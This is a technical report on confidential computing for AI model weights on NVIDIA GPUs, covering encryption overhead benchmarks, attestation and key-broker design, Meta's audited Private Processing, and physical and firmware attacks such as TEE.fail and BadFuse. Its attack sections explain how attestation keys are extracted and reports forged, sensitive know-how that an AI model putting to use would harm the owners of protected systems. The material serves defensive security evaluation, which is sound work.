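Part of the improvement comes from the CPU. NVIDIA's comparison lists confidential computing as supported on Vera but not available on the earlier Grace CPU. The GB200 and GB300 racks use Grace, so they may not offer the same protection as a B200 server with Intel or AMD CPUs.

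NVIDIA launched the Rubin platform in January 2026. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's partners would begin selling systems in the second half of the year, and NVIDIA has since said that the chips are in full production. The security claims come from NVIDIA, and there appears to be no outside study yet comparable to the one on the H100.

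AMD's SEV-SNP protects a VM on an AMD CPU, and SEV-TIO is AMD's CPU-side support for TDISP. Neither can protect data inside an accelerator unless the accelerator has its own protections. A customer considering AMD's Instinct accelerators or Google's TPUs should therefore ask whether the accelerator can block the host from accessing its memory, whether it encrypts its links, and whether outsiders can verify that these protections are on.

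### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid published their benchmark in June 2026. They work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in reporting a low overhead. Their test server had two Intel Xeon 6767P CPUs and eight B200 GPUs, with driver version 595.71.05. They ran each job with confidential computing on and off, using the same GPUs and disks.

| Job | GPUs | Cost of protection |
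|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% lower output |
| The same | 8 | 2.8% and 3.6% lower output in two sessions |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14.4% lower output |
| Qwen3-8B with unmodified SGLang | 1 | 34% to 39% lower output |
| Qwen2.5-72B with modified SGLang | 1 | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision | 8 | 13% more time per step |
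| Training the same model in 8-bit precision | 8 | 24% more time per step |

SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, that copy makes the GPU wait. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker so the GPU could continue.

The headline overhead of 1% to 3% therefore applies to modified software and fairly long answers. The two SGLang rows are for different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much the modification helped. A better comparison is the time per token on one GPU, which the modification cut from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection.

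Confidential computing adds more overhead when answers are short, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. The overhead also depends on how the operator divides the model among the GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across GPUs, which then have to exchange results at each layer. In a test of MiniMax-M2.7 that used tensor parallelism for part of the model, the overhead rose from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In a test of a different model without tensor parallelism, it fell from 11.1% to 1.9%.

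Using fewer GPUs can also help. With four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 produced 94% as many tokens as with eight and lost less throughput to encryption. An operator could run two copies of the model on the same server and get nearly twice the output.

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal inference performance with confidential computing on. It tested Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, on an HGX B300 system with Intel TDX. Across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, output speed fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. The average was 96.1% of normal speed, so 98% reasonably describes the better results but not a typical one. NVIDIA also lists the delay before the first token among its measurements, but gives no figures for it in its table.

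For prompts of 1,024 tokens, the performance loss NVIDIA reported grew from 2.0% with four simultaneous requests to 7.5% with 128. The added overhead of launching GPU tasks should matter less with more requests, so encrypted traffic between the GPUs more likely explains the increase.

In early H100 systems, the GPU computed and read its own memory at normal speed, but the CPU could encrypt only about 4 GB of transfers per second. Jobs that did a lot of computing on little transferred data ran at close to full speed, while jobs that transferred a lot of data for each calculation slowed down. The same pattern holds on Blackwell, with different numbers.

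Asad and Grunseid give two speeds for encrypted transfers from the CPU to a B200: about 10 GB/s in their detailed tests and 3.5 GB/s in a later comparison. They don't explain the difference. Without encryption, the speed was 51.6 GB/s. Loading 140 GB of weights would take 2.7 seconds without encryption, 14 seconds at the higher encrypted speed and 40 seconds at the lower one. The added delay matters for a service that constantly switches between models, but hardly at all for a model that stays loaded for days.

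Adding CPU threads doesn't speed up encrypted GPU transfers, because the driver uses only about one CPU core per GPU for encryption. With 16 threads, transfers to the GPU fell to 5.4 GB/s. Confidential computing also reserves 700 MB of the B200's memory, but it doesn't increase power use.

An operator that needs the output of 1,000 unprotected servers would have to buy about 31 more to make up for a 3% loss, and about 538 more for a 35% loss.

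### Why small tasks lose the most

A language model generates an answer in steps, and each step consists of many small GPU tasks. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one task to the GPU takes 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode. They attribute the extra 12.25 microseconds to the encrypted command channel. The computation itself takes about as long in either mode.

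If a step normally takes time *T* and requires *n* submissions, each with an extra delay *d*, the step now takes *T* + *nd*. The share of output lost is

*nd* / (*T* + *nd*)

In one test, Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B on a single B200 with vLLM, another program for running language models. The GPU answered eight requests at once and produced 1,772 tokens per second without protection. Each step therefore took 8 / 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds. They put the number of submissions at about 185 per step:

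- The extra delay is 185 × 12.25 microseconds = 2.27 milliseconds.
- The protected step takes 4.51 + 2.27 = 6.78 milliseconds.
- The expected output is 8 / 0.00678 = 1,180 tokens per second.

The measured output was 1,179 tokens per second, a loss of 33%.

An operator can reduce the loss by making each step do more work or by submitting tasks in groups. The last two rows of this table apply the formula to hypothetical cases:

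| Case | Submissions per step | Normal step time | Extra delay | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured vLLM run | 185 | 4.51 ms | 2.27 ms | 33% |
| More requests at once, longer steps | 185 | 20 ms | 2.27 ms | 10% |
| Tasks grouped into ten submissions | 10 | 4.51 ms | 0.12 ms | 3% |

NVIDIA's CUDA graphs record a series of tasks as a group, which the CPU can then start with a single command. In an artificial test with 181 tasks per step, confidential computing increased the step time from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds when the program submitted each task separately, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds when all the tasks were in one graph.

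The formula predicts an extra delay of 2.2 milliseconds for the 181 separate submissions in that test, but the actual increase was 3.7 milliseconds. On a system with eight protected GPUs, each submission added about 31 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid therefore treat 12 microseconds per submission as a minimum, and an operator should measure the real workload before buying hardware.

Those measurements need care because confidential mode disables some of the usual timing tools to prevent leaks. One early run appeared to show a 16% loss because previous programs had left the GPU in a bad state. Restarting the system before each test solved the problem, and the real loss was 2%.

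### What the mode does not cover

The operator can still stop the service, but stopping it doesn't expose the customer's data, because the host can't read the keys and a reset destroys them. A customer who can't tolerate an interruption needs a second provider, or at least a second site.

The mode also doesn't fix flaws in the software it protects. If the customer's program writes prompts to an unencrypted log, the operator can read them. An attacker who breaks into the VM through the program's public interface gets the plaintext the program is using. The CUDA drivers run inside the VM too, so the customer has to keep them up to date.

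A flaw in the CPU's protection can expose the GPU too, because the confidential VM holds the data before it goes to the GPU and fully controls the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues cite 12 studies of security flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs and note that such flaws require prompt firmware and microcode updates. Operators should give CPU security updates the same priority as GPU updates. Some physical attacks also extract the CPU's own keys.

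The threat model also excludes an attacker who opens the chip's package. The weights are unencrypted inside the package, so a laboratory that managed to probe the connection between the processor and its memory without destroying the chip could read them.

Finally, the mode doesn't protect a customer who sends the decryption key to a machine on which the operator never turned it on.

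## Verifying a GPU before releasing model weights to it

Before a model owner releases the decryption key for its weights, software called the verifier must examine the machine's evidence and confirm that the GPU is genuine and is running approved firmware in confidential mode. The verifier must also confirm that the evidence describes the GPU's current state rather than an earlier one.

### The checks in order

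The verifier first generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The GPU includes the nonce in the report it signs, which shows that it signed the report after the verifier's request. NVIDIA's nonces are 32 bytes long, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values. An attacker who had saved a billion old reports would have about a 1 in 10⁶⁸ chance of holding one with the right nonce.

The verifier then collects five certificates, which Gu and colleagues traced on an H100. The key in each row of this table signs the certificate in the row above:

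| Certificate | Whose key it vouches for | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs this GPU's reports | The GPU |
| Device identity | The identity key fused into this GPU | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The NVIDIA authority that certifies individual GPUs | The kernel-mode driver |
| Model | The NVIDIA authority for the GPU model | The kernel-mode driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's root authority, which signs its own certificate | The verifier's own copy |

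The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it. If the verifier trusted that certificate, a compromised driver could present a counterfeit chain in which every signature was valid but the root was the attacker's own.

Next, the verifier checks with NVIDIA's revocation service whether each certificate is still good. Expiry dates are little help. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for two Blackwell GPUs, the GPU's certificate chain expires on the last day of the year 9999. Revocation is therefore the only practical way to retire a GPU whose key someone has stolen. Requests to the revocation service have their own nonce, so an attacker can't replay an answer from before the theft.

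If the certificates are valid, the verifier requests the report and checks its signature. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. The verifier uses those versions to download two reference manifests from NVIDIA, checks the manifests' own certificate chains, and compares the hashes in the report with the allowed values. If any hash doesn't match, the GPU isn't in the expected state.

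For example, NVIDIA's manifest for the ConnectX-7, a network card, includes separate 512-bit hashes for four levels of boot firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest*. The manifest omits measurements that don't affect the device's security.

A GPU with outdated firmware can pass all these checks, because the verifier looks up the manifest for whatever version the GPU reports. The model owner also has to set a minimum firmware version.

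### Why new firmware gets a new key

The GPU doesn't sign its reports with the fused identity key. It derives a separate attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. In simplified form,

*k* = *F*(*s*, *m*)

where *s* is the fused secret, *m* is the hash of the firmware and *F* is a one-way function. Someone who learns *k* can't work back to *s*, and any change to *m* produces an unrelated *k*. The GPU uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the public half of *k*.

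If an intruder used a flaw in the boot checks to run altered firmware, that firmware would have a different hash and the GPU would derive a different key, so the intruder could not sign reports with the genuine firmware's key. Intel's sample result also includes a check that the firmware identity in the certificate chain matches the report, which should expose a certificate issued for the altered firmware.

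This only works if the intruder can't change the code that takes the measurement, and if the altered firmware can't read *s*. Anyone who learned *s* could calculate the attestation key for any firmware version.

Ordinary updates to the measured firmware also change the key, so an operator who keeps a list of approved GPUs should identify each one by its device identity certificate, which stays the same.

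### Tying the GPU to the confidential VM

The weights pass through a confidential VM before they reach the GPU, so the verifier also needs evidence from the CPU. The CPU signs a report that contains a hash of the VM's software and a short field that the VM can fill in.

If nothing links the CPU report to the GPU report, a dishonest operator can combine reports from two machines. The first machine has a genuine confidential VM but a GPU in ordinary mode, and the second has a GPU in confidential mode. The operator passes the verifier's nonce to both, then submits the CPU report from the first and the GPU report from the second. Both signatures are valid and both reports contain the right nonce, but the weights go to the unprotected GPU.

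The attack works only if the VM's software accepts GPU evidence from anywhere. Approved software should take the report from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted SPDM session and refuse to use any other GPU. The CPU's report then lets the verifier confirm that the VM is running that software. Buyers of a ready-made service should ask how it handles this attack, because Intel's documentation allows the GPU to be in a different server from the software that requests the evidence.

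The verifier also has to know who will receive the decryption key. The VM can generate a key pair in its private memory and fill the field in the CPU's report with

*r* = *H*(*n* ‖ *P* ‖ *G*)

where *H* is a hash function, *n* is the nonce, *P* is the VM's public key, *G* is the GPU evidence and ‖ means joining the data end to end. The model owner encrypts the decryption key with *P*, so only that VM can recover it. If *r* didn't cover *P*, someone between the two could forward the genuine evidence and substitute their own public key.

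On a server with several GPUs, the model owner should also check that the number of reports matches the number of GPUs the VM uses. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs per request and returns a result for each, along with an overall pass or fail. The overall result covers only the GPUs in the request, so an operator could leave out one that would fail.

### Whom each verifier requires one to trust

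NVIDIA runs three attestation services. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) checks evidence, and the other two handle manifests and revocation. A model owner can send GPU evidence to NRAS, check it with local software, or use Intel Trust Authority, a cloud service that handles CPU and GPU evidence together.

| Verifier | Who examines the GPU evidence | Whom the model owner has to trust | If NRAS can't examine evidence |
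|---|---|---|---|
| Local software | The model owner | NVIDIA for the chip, manifests and revocation status | Checks continue if manifests and revocation status are still available |
| NRAS | NVIDIA | NVIDIA for all of these and for the examination | No result |
| Intel Trust Authority | NVIDIA, at Intel's request | NVIDIA as above, and Intel | No result |

Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence from Intel TDX confidential VMs, forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS and includes NVIDIA's answer in its own signed result. This conveniently gives the model owner a single result for the whole machine, but Intel doesn't independently check the GPU. Intel warns that the nonce can expire if NRAS responds slowly, in which case the request fails and the client has to try again. Intel Trust Authority can use a local copy of NVIDIA's verifier instead, though that copy still needs NVIDIA's manifests and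 revocation status.

Customers who use TDX already trust Intel's CPUs. If they use Intel's attestation service, they also have to trust the staff and software of Intel's cloud, because an intruder there could issue a passing result for a machine that had failed.

For very valuable weights, local verification is the best choice because the model owner doesn't have to trust either cloud verification service. The verifier should run on the owner's machine or in a confidential VM that the owner has already checked, because the operator of an ordinary host could alter it to approve any GPU. A company without the staff to maintain a verifier will probably make fewer mistakes with NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).

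### A key request, accepted and refused

Take the startup that serves a hospital from a cloud provider's GPU servers. It stores its encrypted weights on the provider's disks and keeps the decryption key in a key broker, a program that releases keys only to machines that meet a written policy. The broker runs on the startup's own hardware. Its policy is hypothetical, but the driver and VBIOS versions come from Intel's sample result:

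- The CPU is genuine, its firmware is recent enough, and the VM's measurement matches the startup's approved image.
- The request covers eight B200 GPUs, all in confidential mode with debugging disabled.
- Each GPU has driver 590.48.01 or later and VBIOS 97.00.D9.00.35 or later.
- The revocation service reports every certificate as good.
- The broker issued the nonce within the past 60 seconds and hasn't accepted it before.

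In the reference design from NVIDIA, an agent inside the VM contacts the broker when a program needs a secret. A successful request goes like this:

1. The agent generates a key pair and asks the broker for a nonce.
2. The agent passes the nonce to all eight GPUs and collects their reports and certificates.
3. The agent puts *r* in the CPU's report and sends all the evidence to the broker.
4. The broker checks the evidence against the policy and marks the nonce as used.
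5. The broker encrypts the decryption key with the VM's public key and sends it.
6. The VM decrypts the weights in its private memory and loads them onto the GPUs.

The broker refuses the next three requests, although most of the evidence in each is valid:

| Request | What passes | What fails | What the startup does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU has an outdated VBIOS | Signatures, revocation checks and the comparison with that version's manifest | The policy's minimum version | Asks the provider to update the GPU |
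| NVIDIA has revoked one GPU's certificate | Signatures, versions and hashes | The revocation check | Asks the provider to replace the GPU |
| Someone resends yesterday's successful request | Signatures, revocation checks, versions and hashes | The nonce | Investigates who recorded the request |

A broker that did not check the nonce would send the third requester a key encrypted for yesterday's VM. Most attackers could not decrypt it, but one who had broken into that VM and copied its private key could.

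The policy also has to cover what happens when the revocation service doesn't respond. Refusing every request is safest, but an outage at NVIDIA would then prevent the startup from adding servers. Accepting responses up to six hours old would avoid most of these interruptions, but a GPU could continue to pass for up to six hours after NVIDIA revoked its certificate.

Once the VM has the key, the broker can't take it back. The startup could write its software to ask the broker for permission again every hour and delete the weights if the broker refuses. The startup should also record which machines received the key and what they were running, so it can find the affected machines when a flaw becomes public. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* requires a record of the hardware profile for each deployment.

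### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Some model developers now let customers run proprietary models on-premises. For example, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* states that Dell and SpaceXAI protect model weights in such deployments with confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs. A common format for release conditions would save each developer from inventing its own.

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for this purpose, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). The developer signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes an exchange much like the startup's. The machine's evidence ties a single-use challenge to a measurement of the running software and to a key for the reply. The machine has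 to provide GPU evidence only if the conditions require it, so a developer who wants a protected GPU has to specify one.

The release is a developer preview with a Python toolkit and 91 public tests in four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10 tests). The tests use synthetic evidence and certificates to check whether the reference code follows the protocol. None of them covers the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process and uses a placeholder instead of a real decryption key.

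An implementation could therefore pass all 91 tests and still accept a forged GPU report. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at two cloud providers. That is better evidence that the design works on real hardware, but developers still need to test the exact machines they plan to use. A GPU in ordinary mode is worth including in those tests, to confirm that the broker refuses it.

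WCM also can't distinguish a valid signature made by the approved chip from one made by someone who extracted the chip's key. The TEE.fail attack demonstrated this kind of forgery.

### Meta's Private Processing

Meta uses attestation in Private Processing, which runs AI features such as message summaries for WhatsApp. The system is meant to keep messages secret even from Meta's engineers. It protects users' data more than Meta's weights, but a user's phone, like a key broker, must determine whether to send a secret to a remote machine.

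Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes confidential VMs on AMD CPUs with H100 GPUs. When each VM boots, it checks its GPU using manifests that Meta downloads from NVIDIA in advance. The host, which the VM doesn't trust, delivers these manifests and could supply old ones, so Meta writes the permitted VBIOS versions into the VM's checking code. If the GPU fails a check, the VM shuts down.

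The phone checks the CPU's report, which covers the VM's software and the public key for the connection. It relies on that software to have checked the GPU. The phone also confirms that the software appears in a log run by Cloudflare, so that Meta can't secretly substitute another version. Meta publishes a new list of revoked software every three hours, but each list is valid for 24 hours, so a dishonest operator might be able to use revoked software for up to a day by presenting an old list.

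Trail of Bits examined the system in February 2025, before its launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, reported 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four that would have let an attacker get around attestation:

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Meta's fix |
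|---|---|---|
| The VM loaded environment variables that its measurement didn't cover | Add a malicious library to approved software | Reject dangerous variables and unusual characters |
| The measurement didn't cover the tables that describe the VM's hardware | Invent a device that could read the VM's private memory | Verify the tables during boot |
| The phone relied on the firmware's own statement of its version | Present old, vulnerable firmware as current | Read the version from AMD's signed certificate |
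| The CPU's report contained no nonce | Reuse the report and stolen keys from one compromised VM indefinitely | Include a random value from each connection |

The first flaw resembles the one Wiz found in NVIDIA's container toolkit. In Meta's case, the measurement would still have matched the approved software.

Meta's fix for the third flaw works because AMD, like NVIDIA, derives the key that signs reports from a secret fused into the chip and the firmware version. Compromised firmware can put a false version number in a report, but it can't change the version in the certificate for its signing key.

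The audit also found that the VMs running the language models didn't verify the GPU's attestation. Meta was still building that check, and Hess and colleagues recommended a separate review once it was finished. The audit found too that the phone would accept a suitable AMD CPU even outside Meta's data centers, so an attacker could have extracted the keys from a single CPU in a laboratory and posed as Meta. Meta has since published the identities of its authorized machines in an external log.

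Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, including two of high severity, and left eight minor ones unresolved. A second audit, by NCC Group, listed 21 more, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. This many issues is a reason to commission an audit before relying on any attestation system, especially one built in-house. Most of the flaws Trail of Bits described were in Meta's use of the hardware rather than the hardware itself.

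Outside researchers can obtain the VM images, but at the time of the audit they couldn't rebuild them from public source code. A matching hash therefore showed only that a phone had connected to a VM running the published image. Researchers had to analyze the compiled program to find out what it did.

### When approved code misbehaves

Attestation can't detect a flaw in approved code, or an attack that exploits the flaw after the machine has measured the code. A new report after the attack would contain the same hashes as before. Meta regularly restarts its VMs, which removes an intruder whose code exists only in memory but doesn't fix the flaw they exploited.

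This can happen on the GPU as well as the CPU. When a GPU function finishes, it jumps to a return address stored in memory. Guo and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can overwrite this address by sending a vulnerable GPU program more data than it has room for. The program then runs its own genuine instructions in an order the developer never intended.

In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at NVIDIA, tried to detect such attacks by attesting the execution itself. Before a program runs, their system maps every permitted jump between blocks of its code. During the run, it records the blocks the GPU enters and sends the records to a verifier, which compares them with the map. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, that normally execute the same instruction together, so WarpGuard makes one record per warp rather than one per thread. This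 reduces the data by a factor of up to 32.

WarpGuard also records which GPU program the CPU started, from which point in the CPU's code, and with how many threads. Without this record, an attacker could replace an obstacle detector with another approved model that usually reports a clear path. Checking each program against its own map would not detect this swap.

The researchers reproduced Guo's attack on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots. The attack made one function return into another that should never have run. Both functions belonged to the program, so a check for unknown code found nothing, but the verifier detected the forbidden jump between them. The researchers didn't test the attacks that swap one GPU program for another. Their prototype only prints a list of the programs it detected starting, which a person must inspect.

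Recording every block made eight AI models run 15.5 to 120 times slower. Recording only the start of each function reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times:

| Workload | Slowdown, functions only | Slowdown, every block |
|---|---|---|
| Eight AI models | 1.9 to 6.9 times | 15.5 to 120 times |
| SPECaccel, a suite of GPU programs for servers (average) | 26.7 times | 39.3 times |

Lindenmeier and colleagues call these overheads moderate. They may be acceptable for a robot whose model still answers fast enough, but even with the lowest overhead, a data center would need about 1,900 GPUs to do the work of 1,000. Most of the delay comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code, so built-in tracing hardware could reduce it considerably. Such hardware has kept the overhead below 5% on CPUs, but NVIDIA offers no public equivalent on its GPUs.

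The prototype also isn't secure enough for hostile clouds. It trusts the operating system and the driver, and it keeps its records in GPU memory, where a hijacked program might alter them before the CPU collects them. It identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a 64-bit hash not designed to resist deliberate forgery. It doesn't cover code that an attacker injects or that AI software such as PyTorch generates while running.

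## Judging what survives physical attacks and stolen keys

A valid attestation report proves that someone signed it with a genuine chip's key, but not that the key is still secret. NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on confidential VMs, which run on Intel and AMD server CPUs. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks on these CPUs. Three require opening the server, while the fourth, on an older AMD CPU, works entirely in software.

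### Why equal data becomes equal ciphertext

The CPU encrypts a confidential VM's data before sending it to the memory modules. In simplified form,

*c* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *m*)

where *K* is the key, *a* is the physical address, *m* is a 16-byte block of data and *c* is the ciphertext. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. As Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains, the same data at the same address therefore gives the same ciphertext for as long as the key stays the same.

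If a program stores "yes" or "no" at one address, someone watching the memory bus can't decrypt the answer but can see when the ciphertext returns to an earlier value. If they learn which ciphertext means "yes", they can recognize it every time.

This method works only when the data has few possible values. A 16-byte block of model weights has up to 2¹²⁸, so someone who watched the weights load would probably learn little. Signing keys are an easier target. Intel's attestation uses ECDSA, a standard signature method in which the signer picks a new secret number *k* for each signature and calculates

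*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

Here *d* is the private key, *h* is the hash of the message, and *r*, *s* and *n* are public. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can calculate the private key as *d* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹ mod *n*.

The signing code splits *k* into short pieces and uses each piece to look up an entry in a table. With four-bit pieces, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* needs 64 lookups. An observer who records the ciphertext of all 16 entries can match each lookup to an entry and reconstruct *k*. Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this method in *TEE.fail* to recover an Intel attestation key from one signing operation.

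Mixing a counter into each write would prevent these matches. Intel's SGX, which protects parts of programs called enclaves, varied its encryption this way on PCs. Intel gave up the variation on servers to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Attacks on the memory bus used to seem expensive. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, learned which addresses an enclave used by watching the unencrypted address lines. Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, a figure that Chuang and colleagues call a vast overestimate. The 2025 attacks used cheap interposers between a memory module and its slot:

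| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and a signing key from an AMD confidential VM |

WireTap only monitors the traffic. The researchers built its interposer from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They extracted the key in less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

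Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory traffic instead. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address they control. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM, an earlier attack of this type, by checking for duplicate addresses at boot. Battering RAM passes that check because it creates the duplicates later.

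TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 CPUs. The attack also requires control of the host's kernel. Intel's TDX needs at least eight memory modules, but the researchers' equipment could monitor only one memory channel, so they changed the kernel to make the data they wanted pass through that channel.

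Accounts differ on the time needed. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by someone at the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes, which would still fit into a maintenance visit.

The Intel machine was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status. With its key, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX report, including one with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification. On AMD, they extracted a key that the OpenSSL encryption library was using inside a confidential VM. AMD's ciphertext-hiding feature was on, but it hides encrypted memory only from the hypervisor, not from someone reading the memory bus. They don't report extracting AMD's attestation key, which a separate processor inside the CPU handles.

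Protecting the attestation keys alone wouldn't be enough. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from the enclave of a Secret Network node. They could use it to obtain the master key that protects data across that whole blockchain.

The Hacker News found no evidence of real attacks when the researchers published TEE.fail.

### A borrowed GPU report

Chuang and colleagues also got GPU workloads running outside any TEE to pass NVIDIA's attestation. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, without breaking into a GPU or stealing an NVIDIA key. They attacked two applications, a tool for hosting notebooks and an interface to a language model. Both relied on dstack, software from Phala Network that runs containers in TDX confidential VMs.

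A verifier relies on the approved software in the VM to reject reports from other GPUs. The CPU's report is the only evidence that the VM is running that software, and an attacker with Intel's key can forge that report.

The startup's key broker would have the same problem. An attacker could pass the broker's nonce to a genuine GPU in confidential mode and then sign a CPU report that names the startup's approved VM image. The field that ties the nonce, the GPU evidence and the VM's public key together would be correct, because the attacker filled it in. The broker would find every signature and hash valid and encrypt the weights' decryption key with the attacker's public key.

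The verifier needs a way to reject the stolen CPU key, such as a list of the CPUs it accepts, because NVIDIA can't fix the problem by changing only the GPU's signature.

### BadFuse and the key that no update can replace

AMD designed its attestation keys to survive firmware flaws. Each chip has a secret root seed in its fuses, and the chip derives a different key for each security version of the firmware. Leaving out some layers, the seed for version *v* is

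*s*ᵥ = *H*²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*s*₂₅₅)

which means hashing the root seed *s*₂₅₅ a total of 255 − *v* times. Version 10 receives the result of 245 hashes and version 11 the result of 244. Version 11 can hash its seed once more to get version 10's, but version 10 can't reverse the hash to get version 11's. If an attacker breaks version 10, AMD can release version 11 and customers can refuse reports from anything older.

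Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke this design on EPYC Milan, AMD's server CPU generation from 2021. They needed control of the host and a way to write to its flash chip. They wrote to the chip through the server's BMC, without having to open the server.

The attack started with a flaw in Milan's boot ROM that AMD had disclosed in 2021. AMD's signature covered the encrypted firmware but not the decrypted result, so an attacker who changed the decryption key could make the chip run different code. AMD can't patch the ROM, and Milan doesn't prevent anyone from going back to the old firmware. AMD instead raised the security version of the corrected firmware, so an attacker running the old version could get only the key for that version.

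BadFuse, the second part of the attack, removes that limit. Shen and Qin found that Milan stops firmware from reading the seed's fuses but not from writing to them, and they used this to recover the root seed in two independent ways. In the first, they made the chip accept their own firmware as version 255, which receives the root seed itself. In the second, they inferred the seed from how the derived keys changed after writes to the fuses.

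An attacker with the root seed can calculate the key for every firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released, so the new key a chip gets from a firmware update is no safer than the old one. The customer can't tell whether later security fixes are present, because the attacker can put any version number in a forged report and sign it with the matching key.

According to Sakurai, Intel's attestation keys change with every security update, so a key stolen using TEE.fail stops matching the newest version. But the memory encryption stays the same, so an attacker who still has the machine can repeat the extraction.

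AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 CPUs also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which closes the flaw that the Milan attack starts with. Shen and Qin report missing write protection only for Milan, but that doesn't prove later chips have the protection, and its absence could matter again if a new firmware flaw is found. NVIDIA supports both Milan and the Zen 4 generation, Genoa, for confidential GPUs, so owners of valuable weights should refuse to run them on Milan.

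AMD replied in April 2026 that an internal expert saw no need to act on BadFuse, since the attack first has to exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This argument is weak because AMD's 2021 fix left that flaw usable on old firmware and relied on the root seed staying secret to make it harmless.

For the boot flaw, AMD advises owners to rewrite the flash with an official image. That helps an owner who suspects tampering before delivery, but not a customer whose operator is the attacker.

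### Tapping the GPU's own memory

The high-bandwidth memory of an H100 or B200 is inside the GPU's package, so it has no slot for an interposer. Each stack also has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 on an ordinary DDR5 module. To monitor them, an attacker would have to open the package and probe microscopic wires while keeping the GPU working.

None of the four attacks tried to read this memory, so they don't show whether it would resist an attack. Researchers had little reason to try, because the CPU was an easier target and gave them enough to pass GPU attestation. The lack of a published attack is therefore only weak evidence of safety. Someone who tapped the wires of an H100 would find the weights in plaintext and wouldn't need to build a dictionary.

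When a GPU's memory chips are separate parts on the circuit board, attackers can more easily reach the traffic between the chips and the GPU. NVIDIA says the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts this traffic. Buyers should ask whether writing the same data twice to the same address produces different ciphertext, and whether the GPU detects changed or replayed data.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the physical attacks work. Intel says that its server memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against changed or replayed data, and that it described these limits in a 2021 paper. It didn't plan to issue CVE numbers for WireTap and Battering RAM. Intel's position is the same in its *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as DDR5 platforms to which the research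 extends. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks.

An integrity mode on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 CPUs adds protection against duplicate addresses, the method Battering RAM uses, but Intel doesn't claim that it stops someone from watching the bus. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has said no microcode update can change the encryption engine in current CPUs. Software can avoid some of the leaks, but the researchers expect this to be expensive, according to The Hacker News.

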